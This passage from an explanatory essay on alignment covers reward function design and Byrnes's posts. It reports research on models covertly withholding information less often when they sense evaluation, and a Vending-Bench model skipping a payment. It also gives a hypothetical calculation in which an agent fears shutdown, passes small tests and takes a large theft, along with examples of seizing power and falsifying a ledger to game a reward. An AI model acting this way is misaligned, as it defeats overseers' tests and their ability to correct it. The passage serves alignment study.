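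An agent may also behave well because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI studied this in language models in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that covert actions were rarer when the models had this awareness and more common when they lacked it, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. In Vending-Bench, at least one model recognised the simulation and used that as an excuse to skip a payment, so awareness can bias a test in either direction.

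The money drive would give a capable agent its own reason to pass tests. Earlier, the lamp agent stood to lose 1.08 million if its developers switched it off after one year. Suppose it sees a chance to steal 5,000 without anyone noticing, but suspects a trap that would lead to its shutdown. If p is the chance of a trap, it should refuse whenever

p × 1,080,000 > (1 − p) × 5,000,

which is whenever p is above about 0.5%. If the prize is a billion, the same calculation tells it to refuse only when p is above about 99.9%. An agent could therefore turn down every small temptation its developers offered and still take the first enormous one.

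### A field of reward function design

Neither theory nor testing can yet show that a drive is safe, so Byrnes argued in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025) that many more people should study reward functions. The reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code, but a small change to it can reverse what the agent learns. For example, if a programmer swaps the rewards for winning and losing at Othello, a program like AlphaZero becomes as good at losing as it would have been at winning.

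He sees the same neglect in neuroscience. Most researchers who connect the brain with AI study how rewards train the cortex and basal ganglia, and almost none study how the hypothalamus and brainstem compute those rewards. He wants work that combines biology, AI and alignment, including experiments and maps of the brain's wiring that could test his hypotheses about compassion and norm-following. He also thinks AI researchers have considered too narrow a range of possible rewards.

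His companion post *Reward Function Design* (2025) collects several ideas for widening that range. One is that an agent can care about how events unfold as well as how they end. Byrnes sketches an agent that rates each plan both by how many paperclips it would produce and by how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". The word "remain" matters because an agent that cared only whether humans ended up in control could seize power now and hand it back later. A lamp agent could similarly rate plans by profit and by whether its owner remained in charge throughout. This suggests an answer to the second question but not the first, because the developers would still need code that could find and score the idea of being in charge.

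Some readers doubted that reward functions are as important as Byrnes claims. He had contrasted a person, who can learn to drive with about 30 hours of practice, with self-driving cars, which took many experts and billions of dollars. One reader replied that learner drivers already have years of experience of the world, and that people have spent a century designing cars and roads to suit human drivers. Byrnes agreed that reward functions don't explain why people are so capable. He thinks a quite simple reward function could be enough for a superintelligence, but not for a superintelligence that cared about people.

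Another reader suggested searching for good rewards automatically, by trying many combinations in simulations where agents interact. Byrnes expects developers to need some trial and error, because people vary in the strength of their drives and those at either extreme tend to have serious psychological problems. But a search can succeed only if its range includes a good reward, and the result might not carry over to the real world. For example, agents that grew up among other AIs might feel compassion for AIs and none for humans.

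### Can a single number be safe?

A more basic objection is that reward design might fail even in principle. One of Byrnes's readers argued that optimising any single number hard enough will push a very capable agent towards extreme outcomes, so no number, however cleverly designed, could be safe on its own. Developers would also have to impose constraints, inspect the agent's internal workings, or keep several objectives separate.

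The hackability theorem gives this objection some support, since any non-trivial substitute that isn't equivalent to the true reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. But it doesn't show that using a single number is the problem, because a reward equivalent to the true one would also be a single number. As Vamplew and colleagues note, Silver's group held that one number can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk. Skalse leaves open whether reward functions are the right way to specify goals, and mentions rewards with several numbers as an alternative.

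Byrnes answers that a suitable reward function probably exists, because humans seem to have one. Theirs at least sometimes leads to compassion and respect for norms, in people who can also do impressive science. On his account, it does this partly by responding to thoughts, as the social rewards do. The objection may therefore be stronger against rewards computed only from outward results. He admits that nobody has a reward function they have strong reason to trust, and that there may not be one, which would be useful to know if true.

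Humans are good evidence that innate rewards can produce some concern for others. They are weaker evidence about what a strong optimiser would do with the same rewards, because no person has copied themselves, redesigned their own brain or outplanned the rest of humanity. People also game their innate rewards, with video games and fentanyl for example, and a machine with a perfect copy of the human reward function might find many more ways to do so.

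Some readers think a single number can be made safer. One, commenting on *Reward Function Design*, proposes passing the agent's existing reward w through a formula for constant risk aversion, usually written 1 − e<sup>−aw</sup>, where a sets the degree of caution. The reader claims this makes reward hacking trivial to prevent because the formula is easy to verify. That seems wrong for the money drive. A larger w always gives a larger result, so the formula changes which gambles the agent accepts but not which certain outcome scores highest. If a falsified ledger scored highest without the formula, it would still score highest with it.

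Another reader suggests that an agent could treat its reward as evidence of what is valuable, rather than as valuable in itself. An agent that wasn't sure the bank's record measured anything worthwhile would hesitate before doing something irreversible to increase it. This addresses a weakness of the money drive, which rewards a falsified balance as much as a real one. But the developers would have to specify what the balance is evidence of. If it is evidence of what the owner wants, they would again need code for the supervisor drive.
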